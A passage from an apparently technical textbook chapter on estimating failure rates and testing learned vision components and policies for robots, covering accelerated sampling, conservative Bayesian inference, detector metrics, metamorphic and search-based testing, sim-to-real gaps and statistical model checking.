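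Suppose low sun shines into the camera in one image in 1,000, and the network fails on 20% of these images and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.02%, so a test on 1,000 ordinary images would most likely produce no failures. If an engineer instead simulates 1,000 images, half with low sun, the network will fail on about 100. Each low-sun image has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. The typical error of this estimate is about a tenth of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 images to be as precise.

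The estimate depends on the assumption that low sun affects one image in 1,000. If the true figure is one in 100, the real failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate. The estimate can also be wrong if the network fails in ways the engineer did not expect. Suppose it also fails on one ordinary image in 10,000, which raises the true rate to about 0.03%. The test contains only 500 ordinary images, so about 95 out of 100 such tests will miss these failures and still give an estimate of 0.02%. In the other five, a single ordinary failure, with a weight of about 2, will raise the estimate to about 0.22%.

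*Splitting* suits failures that develop in stages, such as a robot drifting towards a closed glass door. The engineer starts 1,000 simulated runs, and about 100 come within a metre of the glass. The simulator saves those 100 situations and starts 1,000 new runs from them. About 100 of these come within half a metre, and 1,000 more runs started from those situations produce about 100 collisions. The estimated probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The 3,000 partial runs produce about 100 collisions, whereas 3,000 complete runs would produce about three.

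However, all the later runs descend from the first 100 saved situations. If most real collisions start in a way that the first 1,000 runs never produced, perhaps with a trolley hiding the door frame, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the results will show it. The copies also need to develop differently after each restart. If the network misreads one particular door every time, it will do so in every copy, and 100 collisions may then be little more evidence than one.

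Both methods estimate the failure rate of the simulated robot. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that accelerated testing typically depends on a validated simulation or similarly detailed information.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Few teams can run 3 million failure-free trials, but most know something about a component before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor first writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The assessor then updates the probability of each rate according to how likely the test results would be at that rate. The updated distribution is called the *posterior*.

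In the framework by Zhao and colleagues, evidence from development gives some initial confidence that the failure rate is low, and failure-free operation then increases that confidence. They use a simplified case to show how a formal proof could provide the initial confidence. A tool proves that the network's answer does not change within a small distance of each correctly classified example. If all inputs within that distance have the same true label as the example, failures can occur only outside the proven regions. If every input is also equally likely, the failure rate is at most the share of the input space outside those regions. The tool may have bugs and the assumption about labels may be wrong, so the assessor holds this conclusion with a confidence θ below 100%.

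Zhao and colleagues' example has a single input dimension, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands, and small regions around the test images would cover almost none of that space. They acknowledge that how to relate a failure rate to other development work, such as the choice of network or the training procedure, is an open problem, and that expert judgement seems inevitable.

An assessor who can justify only one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 10,000", does not have a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Let θ be the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the larger rate that the safety case can tolerate. After n clean trials, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most b is

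θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The worst prior puts probability θ at a failure rate of ε and the remaining probability just above b, where an unacceptable component is most likely to pass. The table shows how many failure-free trials this prior requires for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

| Initial confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
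|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without any prior, the Clopper-Pearson bound takes about 3,000 trials.

Zhao and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials, whereas the conservative method with the same initial confidence needs about 13,500. Although the uniform prior gives a rate of at most one in 10,000 only a 0.01% chance, which sounds cautious, it assigns 99% of its probability to failure rates above 1%, which a few hundred clean trials are enough to rule out. Much of the final confidence therefore comes from a part of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

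The table also shows why critics say that the prior decides the result. Raising the initial confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the required trials by more than 2,400, and at 95% no tests are needed. Defenders can reply that the assumption is at least visible, so a sceptical reader can put in a lower number. This reply is fair only if the assessor publishes the results for a range of priors. The conservative method prevents assessors from inventing the details of a prior, but it does not protect against an initial confidence that is too high.

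A single failure can outweigh a long record of failure-free operation. Salako and Muhammad analyse a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has evidence that the total failure rate is at least some tiny value, but no evidence about the rate of each type of failure. A good monitor might then be one that never raises false alarms. A single false alarm rules out that possibility. Because the method always assumes the worst case, the assessor's confidence then drops to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

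If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover after a failure, but slowly. In one of the paper's cases, a single failure after about 900 billion correct classifications means that another 10 trillion are needed, about a thousand times more than if the analysis ignored the type of failure. For the delivery robot, it is therefore useful to record whether each error was a false "open" or a false "closed", not just that an error occurred.

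### Dependent trials, reused tests and guessed profiles

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials, but successive images of the same door are seldom independent. To describe this, Salako and Zhao add a second number, λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of n clean trials becomes

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]^(n−1).

A component that fails on 1% of images has a 5% chance of processing 300 images without a failure if the images are independent. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance of no failures in 300 images is 73%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,950 images.

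Merely suspecting such clustering can also limit how much confidence an assessor gains from testing. In one of their examples, Salako and Zhao allowed a 5% chance that the results were positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulated, the conservative confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because an extremely long run without failures strongly supports the possibility that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

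In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not collapse in this way if there is some chance that the software has no faults. This could help with a simple reactor protection system, but not with a camera-based network, which is certain to make some mistakes. The later results show that dependence between tests can matter a great deal. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had reported a belief that it matters little when failures are rare, but had asked for further study.

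Counting doors or visits as trials, instead of images, removes much of the dependence but leaves far fewer trials. In the YOLOv12 figures, Herd and colleagues count each person as a trial, but the 24,650 people appear in at most 10,000 images, and everyone in an image shares the same light and weather.

Reusing test images to choose between versions of a network can make the chosen version look more reliable than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, tests them all on the same 1,000 images and keeps one with no failures. If every version fails on 0.3% of images, each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%, provided their results are independent. The chosen version's result is then poor evidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. The team can test that version on new images, or require each version to pass about 2,000 images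 without a failure, which brings the overall chance of a false pass back to about 5%. Neither the simple bound nor the correction is valid if engineers also use the test images that a network got wrong for further training.

Salako and Zhao point out that a test record with no failures can also mean that the tests were too easy or that some failures went unnoticed. If a person checking the results overlooks half of the failures, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one.

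The operational profile is often a guess, especially before the robot has a log. If the list of situations is complete, one can avoid the guess by quoting the rate for the worst situation, which is 5% in the day-and-night example. But the list may be incomplete. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that many autonomous systems work in surroundings that nobody can fully specify and that change over time. Suppose 2% of the images show mirrored doors, which nobody thought to include, and the network fails on half of them. The overall failure rate in the building with 10% night use is then about 1.6% instead of 0.59%, even if every measured rate was correct.

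## Testing vision components

All of these sample sizes require a definition of failure, which for a vision component depends on the rest of the robot. A detector that misses a person 30 metres away has made a mistake, but a robot moving at walking pace has plenty of time to detect the person later.

### From a safety need to a requirement

Suppose a faster version of the delivery robot drives between buildings at 4 metres per second and must stop before it touches anyone. Its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs two seconds and 4 metres to stop. It travels another 2 metres in the half second before that, while the camera takes images, the network processes them and the brakes engage. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.75 metres in those 2.5 seconds. The total is 9.75 metres, so the robot has to notice anyone who comes within 10 metres.

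If the half second leaves time for three images, the requirement might be that in 99.9% of approaches, the component reports the person in at least one of them. Testers can measure this because a laser or tape measure gives the true distance.

The requirement concerns a sequence of images, so a detector's score on single images can be misleading. Suppose detector A misses people in 2% of images and detector B in 10%. B's misses are independent, so it misses the person in all three images in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of approaches, which just meets the requirement. A never detects people in dark coats but detects everyone else, so it misses the person in all three images in 2% of approaches, 20 times as often as B.

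False alarms need a limit too. Rueß and Burton discuss an automatic emergency brake for cars, which can miss a real object or react to one that is not there, and point out that braking wrongly can also cause severe harm. If detector B reports a nonexistent person in 1% of images, a robot that brakes at every report will brake for nothing in about 3% of groups of three images. If the decision-maker uses the same detector but waits for two reports out of three, this falls to 0.03%, but the share of missed people rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

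A component usually has to meet a stricter requirement than the robot does, because other parts add their own errors. In an example from the European Space Agency's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study of planetary rovers, a path-finding component must find paths that stay 100 centimetres from obstacles so that the rover stays 50 centimetres away.

### Choosing the test images

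*Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires evidence about every operating scenario the developers have defined. It also requires test data that are disjoint from the training data. Using different files isn't enough, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. Separating the data by building or by day is safer.

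Testers can cover the scenarios by listing the conditions and combining them. ESA did this for a simulated rover with a small neural network for detecting unusual objects. Two routes, three times of day, six positions for the object and three kinds of object gave 108 scenes. A model checker generated the scenarios from a simplified model of the rover and its surroundings, and another program turned them into inputs for the simulator. A monitor then checked whether the rover had behaved correctly and whether the run had contained the planned conditions. Without the second check, a run could count as a test of conditions the rover never reached.

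The rover detected the object in 60 of the 108 scenes (56%), compared with 80% for the network alone. It raised false alarms in 5 of 132 images (4%), compared with 16% for the network. ESA attributes the lower detection rate to inaccuracies that emerge only in the complete system. It also warns that the false-alarm figure comes from a very small terrain, a grid of three by three tiles. Part of the gap in detection may arise because the network was tested on small patches cut from images, while the rover had to find the object during a drive.

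The number of combinations grows quickly. Five distances, four kinds of lighting, six kinds of clothing and ten backgrounds give 1,200 scenes. Testers can cover every pair of conditions rather than every combination, which takes at least 60 scenes, but they may then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a dark coat at dusk in front of a hedge.

### Recall, precision and overlap

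An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class and a score. To decide whether a box is correct, testers compare it with one drawn by a person. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their intersection over union is about 0.67. The detector's box counts as correct if the test requires at least 0.5, but not if it requires 0.75.

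Testers measure both recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, and *precision*, the share of its reports that were correct. If 100 people appear in the test images and the detector finds 90 of them but also reports 30 who are not there, its recall is 90% and its precision is 90/120, or 75%. Precision depends heavily on how many people the images contain. On images of empty paths, the same detector would have a precision of zero. For a robot that spends most of its time on empty paths, the false alarm rate per hour is more informative.

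A lower score threshold makes the detector report more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Published comparisons mostly give the mean of average precision over all classes, *mAP*. However, a robot runs at one threshold, so its builders cannot determine from mAP how many people it will miss.

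High overlap doesn't guarantee a correct distance either. Some robots use the point where the box meets the ground to estimate how far away a person is. If the camera is 1 metre above the ground and has a focal length of 500 pixels, the feet of a person 5 metres away appear 500 × 1/5 = 100 pixels below the horizon. If the box stops 20 pixels above the feet, the robot calculates a distance of 500/80 = 6.25 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall fills 170 pixels at 5 metres, so the overlap is still 150/170 = 0.88, which is very good by the usual standard.

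The table shows how many people an invented detector found in a test with 2,000 people.

| True distance | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 792 of 800 | 97 of 100 |
| 5 to 10 m | 582 of 600 | 70 of 100 |
| Over 10 m | 240 of 300 | 30 of 100 |

Overall recall is 90.6%. Of the 189 people the detector missed, 130 were more than 10 metres away, where the stopping requirement does not apply. Of the other 59, more than half were between 5 and 10 metres away at dusk. Improving the detector only for distant people in daylight could raise overall recall by up to three percentage points without making the robot any safer. Testers need the same breakdown by class, because the robot may still stop if it mistakes a person for a trolley but will not if it mistakes them for a shadow.

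### Corrupted images

Real images of fog, glare or a dirty lens are hard to collect, so testers add artificial noise, blur or fog to ordinary labelled images in steps of increasing severity and measure the accuracy again. The labels stay valid because these changes don't move anything in the image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes *COCO-C*, which applies every type of corruption at every severity to every image in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With 15 types at five severities, 1,000 photographs become 75,000 test images.

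These tests show which disturbances a network tolerates badly. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four recent detectors all lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe. Accuracy also depends on the type of corruption. In *REOBench* (2025), a network that detects objects in satellite images had an mAP of 62.3 on clean images and an average of 56.8 over 12 corruptions, ranging from 60.9 when the image was shifted to 51.6 when it was rescaled.

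Corrupting images can also help to show which stage of a vision system is weak. Robots that pick things up often detect an object first and then estimate its position and orientation (its pose) from that part of the image. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) describes two tests for such systems. One corrupts the whole image. The other runs the detector on a clean image and corrupts only the region passed to the pose estimator, so any loss in performance must come from the pose estimator. Under eight corruptions of the whole image, the paper's own single-stage method lost 14% of its performance on average, while the older methods lost between 19% and 37%.

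A severity level has no physical unit. "Fog at level 3" does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so nobody can look up how often the robot will meet it, and the result cannot go into a failure rate that weights each condition by how often it occurs in use. Seventy-five altered copies of one doorway image still test the network on only one doorway. A network trained on the same artificial fog may also do well on the test and still fail in real fog.

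### Metamorphic tests

Most images that a robot records have no labels. *Metamorphic testing* finds a network's errors on these images by comparing its answers to related images. Each test checks a *metamorphic relation*, which *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) defines as a relationship that must hold between the inputs and outputs of several runs. For example, a recognition system should find the same objects in a video whether the video is played forwards or backwards.

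Suppose the delivery robot's detector reports a person between columns 100 and 160 of an unlabelled image 640 pixels wide. If the tester mirrors the image, the detector should report a person between columns 480 and 540, give or take a few pixels. If it reports nobody, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the tester knows this without looking at either image. If the detector misses the person in both versions, the relation holds and the test passes.

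The relation has to be right. Mirroring a picture of a door hinged on the left should change the answer to "hinged on the right", so a test that checks for the same answer would report a correct answer as an error.

In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested two networks that an underwater robot could use to find rubbish. They started from 30 images that one of the networks, BLIP, had classified correctly. They applied up to six small changes, including rotation by at most 5 degrees, zoom between 0.7 and 1.3 and a sideways shift of at most 3%. BLIP should count the same objects before and after the changes.

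BLIP's counts differed in 38% of attempts with one randomly chosen change and in 59% with all six changes. Yousaf and colleagues also used a search algorithm to look for the smallest change with the largest effect. With a single change, the search produced a difference in 93% of attempts. The other network, CLIP, gives scores instead of counts, so its result depends on how large a difference qualifies as an error. With one change, the search produced errors in 73% of attempts at a threshold of 1%, but in none at 5%.

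These percentages measure how easily a test can provoke an inconsistent answer, not how often the robot would give one at sea. Some may also overstate the problem, because zooming by 1.3 while keeping the image size constant cuts away about 40% of the picture and may remove a fish at the edge. The test also counts any change in the number of animals or plants as an inconsistency, even though the robot's job is to collect rubbish.

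### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, since a test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs. Since 2017, researchers have looked for a similar measure for neural networks. The original measure, *neuron coverage*, counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If a test set covers 800 of 1,000 neurons, its coverage is 80%. A finer measure divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many other measures. Testers use such measures to choose images without labelling them, by keeping those that raise coverage.

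The analogy with program code is weak. A programmer's mistake may be in one particular line, but a network's errors seldom lie in a single neuron, and activating a neuron once reveals little about it. A detector may miss a person in a dark coat because it processes the image much as it would an image of an empty path. The image with the person would then activate hardly any neurons that earlier images hadn't, so a tester who chose images by coverage might discard it.

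*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure called NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread, without using thresholds. For one neuron, this spread is the variance. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set can find everything that the smaller one could.

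The inventors of NLC proposed a remedy: ignore any test that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. For example, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if +10 and −10 do. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell when they have done enough.

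Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that had put NLC ahead of its rivals. The original study assumed that more varied test sets must have higher coverage and ranked the measures on that basis. Kim and colleagues object that coverage and variety are different, so a good score in that comparison doesn't show that a measure helps to find faults. They mention one measure that correlates strongly with fault detection, Input Domain Coverage, which is based on the variety of the images and not on the neurons. For a robot, a list of the distances, lighting and clothing tested gives similar information in terms an engineer can relate to the requirement.

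Neuron coverage criteria can also require a lot of computation. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), one criterion compares every test with every other, so doubling the number of tests roughly quadruples the work.

### Searching for scenes that fail

A simulator lets testers search for failures instead of waiting for them. They describe a scene by a few numbers, such as the height of the sun and the person's position and coat colour, and score each run by a measure such as the smallest distance between robot and person. An optimiser then looks for scenes with a low score. *Bayesian optimisation*, a common method, fits a simple statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to pick the next scene, either where the predicted score is low or where the prediction is uncertain.

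VerifAI is a toolkit for this kind of search. Mitra and colleagues describe studies of cars, taxiing aircraft, drones and indoor robots that used it with Scenic, a language for specifying the range of possible scenes. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI to search for unsafe runs in lane keeping and automatic braking. If it found one, they used the recorded perception errors to design a better controller and searched again. They stopped when the search found no unsafe run within a fixed number of attempts.

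That stopping rule does not prove that no unsafe scene exists. The optimiser works best when the score falls gradually as a scene approaches failure, so it may miss an abrupt failure, such as a network that works at one sun angle and fails one degree further on. The search also covers only what the scene description includes, so it will never try a mirrored door unless someone has listed mirrored doors as an option.

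Other searches alter the images directly. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with tape, using a neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. The search placed up to ten small circles of noise on the image, covering less than 10% of it. It aimed to change the steering command as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible.

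Earlier methods had often fitted a pattern to a single image. Sohail and colleagues sorted 16,048 recorded images into 51 groups by appearance and by the robot's movement, took one image from each group, and required each pattern to work on all 51. They also placed the noise mainly where the network was most sensitive. In a typical run, 70% of the resulting patterns drove the simulated robot off the track, compared with 54% for a search without this guidance. As with the underwater images, the 70% measures how well the search worked, not how often dirt or glare would cover those parts of a real lens.

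### Proofs around single images

A *local robustness* proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a chosen one by at most ε in each pixel. There are infinitely many such images, so testing them one at a time could not cover them all.

One way to obtain such a proof is to send ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Take a network with only two pixels, a and b, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. It computes

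score = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, b − a) − 0.3

and answers "closed" if the score is positive. For the image a = 0.6, b = 0.4, the score is 0.8 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.5.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The term 2a − b then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and b − a is never above zero. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the answer is "closed" for every image in the range. If the pixels can change by up to 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.3, and the proof fails. An image in this wider range, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, does get a different answer. In a large network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the calculation can fail even when no such image exists.

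The proof does not show that the answer is right. If the door in the original picture is open, the network is provably wrong about every picture in the range. These pictures differ from the original mostly by faint noise and slight changes in brightness. If a white door frame stands next to a dark gap and the camera moves by one pixel, the pixels along the edge may change from 0.9 to 0.1. A proof for changes of up to 0.03 does not cover the new picture, although a person would hardly see the difference.

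Some researchers therefore try to prove that properties hold when the robot's position changes, instead of when the brightness changes. Mitra and colleagues describe studies of taxiing aircraft in which the camera is replaced by a second network, trained to generate the view from any position. A tool can then analyse the two networks together. The result covers movements of the aircraft, but only for pictures that the second network can produce.

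### Simulated and real images

Searches and large test grids rely on simulators, so their value depends on how closely simulated images resemble real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the *simulation-to-reality gap* as the difference between what is observed in simulation and its real-world counterpart. Much of this gap comes from the sensors. *VisionSIM* (2026) notes that simulators typically render sharp, noise-free images, while a real camera may blur the same scene heavily during a long exposure.

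In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a robot searched for objects using detectors that the team had set up in simulation. On the real robot, motion blur and distortion from the camera's shutter made the detectors miss objects as prominent as wheelie bins. The team had to lower the detectors' score thresholds, so any false-alarm rate measured with the old thresholds no longer applied.

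Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a small model car and a detailed simulation of it. They tested one system that steers directly from camera images and another that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They ran each system in four ways: in full simulation, on the physical car with simulated sensor data, on the physical car with virtual objects inserted into its real sensor data (*mixed reality*), and in the real world. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

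| System and scene | Real world | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles in and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

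The simulation showed the camera system failing at a bend that the real car handled, and succeeding in an unfamiliar room where the real car failed every time. At the bend, a real car given simulated images also failed in all five runs, so the simulated images, not the simulated motion, caused the failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the depth sensor's output with the true positions of the obstacles, the depth-sensor system stopped failing in the real world, and its simulated path came much closer to the real one. The groups are small, especially the three runs in the unfamiliar room, but the depth-sensor comparison is strong evidence that perception caused that system's failures.

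Sohail and colleagues made a similar comparison with their noise patterns. They chose 60 patterns, half of which had driven the simulated robot off the track, and ran each once on the real robot. They compared each real run with two simulated runs of the same pattern, giving 120 comparisons. The simulator predicted a failure 61 times and was right 58 times. It predicted a safe run 59 times, and in 28 of those cases the real robot left the track.

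The two tracks had different shapes, and the real one had tighter turns, so the track rather than the images may explain some of the 28 misses. The 120 comparisons also rest on only 60 real runs. Even so, the result suggests that a failure in simulation is worth investigating, but success in simulation was little better than a coin toss at predicting whether the real robot would stay on the track.

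Similar overall success rates in simulation and in the real world are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can come from different failures. The robot in *OpenGuide* (2025), which searches for household objects for people with impaired vision, succeeded in 26 of 48 real trials, close to its rate in simulation. Detection errors caused 11 of the failures. The model car shows how failures can differ between the two settings. Its camera system failed in 5 of 13 runs in one and 3 of 13 in the other, but no scene caused a failure in both.

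Engineers in the industry describe the same difficulty. According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which covers several companies that test self-driving systems, a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. A sensible check for each condition is to recreate a sample of the real test scenes in the simulator and compare the misses and false alarms on the real and simulated versions.

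### Errors that matter to the decision

Many errors on single images have no noticeable effect on the robot's behaviour. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second and its heading is wrong by 20 degrees for a tenth of a second, it ends up about 3 centimetres to one side. An error of only 2 degrees that lasts ten seconds moves it 35 centimetres, perhaps into the door frame. Sohail and colleagues make the same point about steering networks, noting that a large change in the output need not cause a failure and that a series of small changes can add up to one. In their tests, the simulated robot stayed on the track with about 30% of the patterns that the search had selected.

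The decision-maker also affects which perception errors matter. Ghosh and colleagues left the perception component unchanged and redesigned the controller to tolerate perception errors. Their error model covers only situations where the controller cannot tolerate them. A different controller would need a different error model, even with the same camera and network.

At dusk, the invented detector fails the requirement for the robot that drives at 4 metres per second. It finds only 70% of people between 5 and 10 metres away, so even if its misses were independent, it would miss a person in three images in a row in 2.7% of approaches, 27 times the permitted share. The builders could retrain it or limit the robot to 2 metres per second after sunset. At that speed, the robot and the approaching person together need only 4.25 metres. The detector found 97 of 100 people under 5 metres away at dusk,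 which would be ample if misses in successive images were independent. But if it missed the other three people because of their dark coats, it would miss them in every image, and the robot would fail in 3% of approaches. Testers cannot distinguish these cases from single photographs, so they have to film people walking towards the robot.

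## Testing and analysing learned policies

Recorded video of people walking towards the robot is a fair test of a detector, because the detector's outputs do not change the video. It is not a fair test of a learned policy, because the policy chooses the robot's movements. Each mistake the policy makes changes what the camera sees next, and video recorded in advance cannot include those images.

### Why single inputs are not enough

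Suppose a policy learned to drive through doorways by imitating a skilled operator who nearly always stayed in the middle of the gap. On images from the operator's runs, it gives a wrong command once in 1,000 steps. A wrong command moves the robot to one side, where it has had almost no training, and from there it is as likely to hit the frame as to get back to the middle. If a crossing takes 50 steps, the robot strays in about 5% of crossings and hits the frame in about 2.5%. A test on the operator's images would show 99.9% accuracy but include very few views from the side.

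*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a more extreme case from Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses an icy grid with holes. A learned policy copies an expert's move on every square except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it may lose most games if that square lies on its usual route. The paper therefore recommends simulating whole games with both policies and comparing their average rewards.

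### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, turn this idea into a general method. It needs a trained network and a model of the task, and it works as follows:

1. An engineer writes the task as a Markov decision process.
2. The model checker starts a run and passes the current state to the network, which returns an action.
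3. If the model does not allow that action, the run ends in a special "stalled" state. Otherwise, the model checker draws the next state at random and asks the network again.
4. The run continues until the robot reaches the goal or crashes, up to a limit of 10,000 steps.
5. The model checker repeats the runs until its estimate of the probability has an error of at most 0.01, with 95% confidence.

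Because the network makes every choice, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, which statistical model checking requires. This method does not require analysing the inside of the network.

Gros and colleagues tried the method on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game used as a very simple driving problem. A vehicle moves on a grid from a start line to a goal line without touching a wall. At each step, the network can change the horizontal and vertical speeds by at most one unit each, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action fails and the speed stays the same. The network receives 15 numbers, including the position, the speed and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash.

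Gros and colleagues started runs from every square of three maps. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest map, but above 0.5 over large areas of the other two. They then raised the probability of a failed action to 0.5 on the larger of the two ordinary tracks. To separate the network's weaknesses from the difficulty of the task, they used probabilistic model checking without the network to find the best result any policy could achieve. The network matched that result only near the goal line.

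The method also found faults that average reward, the usual measure of training progress, did not reveal. Between 70,000 and 90,000 practice runs, the average reward rose slightly, so an engineer would normally keep the later network. But in one area near the start, that network's probability of reaching the goal had dropped below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always began training at the start line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive in the upper part. Starting the training runs from random squares fixed this.

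The number of simulated runs needed depends on how variable the outcomes are. By the usual approximation, estimating the crash probability to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 runs if the vehicle crashes half the time, but only about 750 if it crashes 2% of the time. Gros and colleagues found that half-trained networks took longest to analyse, because their outcomes varied more than those of barely trained networks, which almost always crashed, or well-trained ones, which almost always arrived. Model size mattered less. On enlarged maps with up to almost 150 million states, the number of runs per starting square hardly grew, although each run took longer.

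As with AS2FM, an error of 0.01 can hide rare failures. The 95% confidence also applies to each square separately, so on a map with 400 starting squares, about 20 estimates could be off by more than 0.01.

Exact calculation avoids the sampling error. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes COOL-MC, a tool that builds the Markov chain step by step so that a probabilistic model checker can compute the crash probability. Because the policy fixes the actions, the chain needs only the states that the policy can reach. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) handles policies that choose at random, for example braking with probability 0.9 and accelerating with probability 0.1, by including every action whose probability is above zero. Unlike sampling, exact calculation requires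 the reachable states to fit in the computer's memory.

Sampling and exact calculation both need a formal model of the task. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points this out for sampling. The Racetrack network also receives the car's exact position and speed. Gros and colleagues leave camera-based networks to future work, because the model would then have to represent what the images show.

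### A Markov chain built from recorded runs

If nobody can write a model of the robot's surroundings, testers can build a simpler one from recorded runs. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, did this for a small wheeled robot that steers using a laser scanner and a neural network trained by trial and error (*deep reinforcement learning*). Their model tracks only how much danger the robot is in, not where it is. Being more than 3 metres from the nearest obstacle counts as negligible risk. Closer distances are divided into three levels of "benign failure", the lowest of which covers 2 to 3 metres, and the level beyond these is a crash.

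They label every moment of the recorded runs with one of these states and count how often each state follows each other state. Dividing each count by the total for its starting state gives the transition probabilities. The mission also ends at each step with probability 1/l, where l is the average length of a mission.

An invented example with only three states shows the calculation. Out of 1,000 steps that began far from obstacles, 950 ended far away and 50 ended near one. Out of 500 that began near an obstacle, 300 ended far away, 195 ended near and five ended in a crash. Missions last 50 steps on average, so the mission continues with probability 0.98 at each step. If x is the probability of a crash before the mission ends when the robot starts far away, and y is the same probability when it starts near, then

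x = 0.98 × (0.95x + 0.05y)
y = 0.98 × (0.60x + 0.39y + 0.01).

The solution is x = 3.5%. This value depends heavily on the five crashes, which give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.3% for the crash rate per step near an obstacle. Putting these limits into the equations gives x a range of about 1.2% to 7.6%. Dong and colleagues mention that such intervals can be calculated but use only the single best estimates.

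A model like this can answer more questions than whether the robot crashes. Dong and colleagues note that a policy that drives in circles forever is safe but useless. They define five properties for the model checker PRISM:

- *safety* is the probability of completing the mission without a crash;
- *resilience* measures how far and how long the robot strays into risky states during a successful mission;
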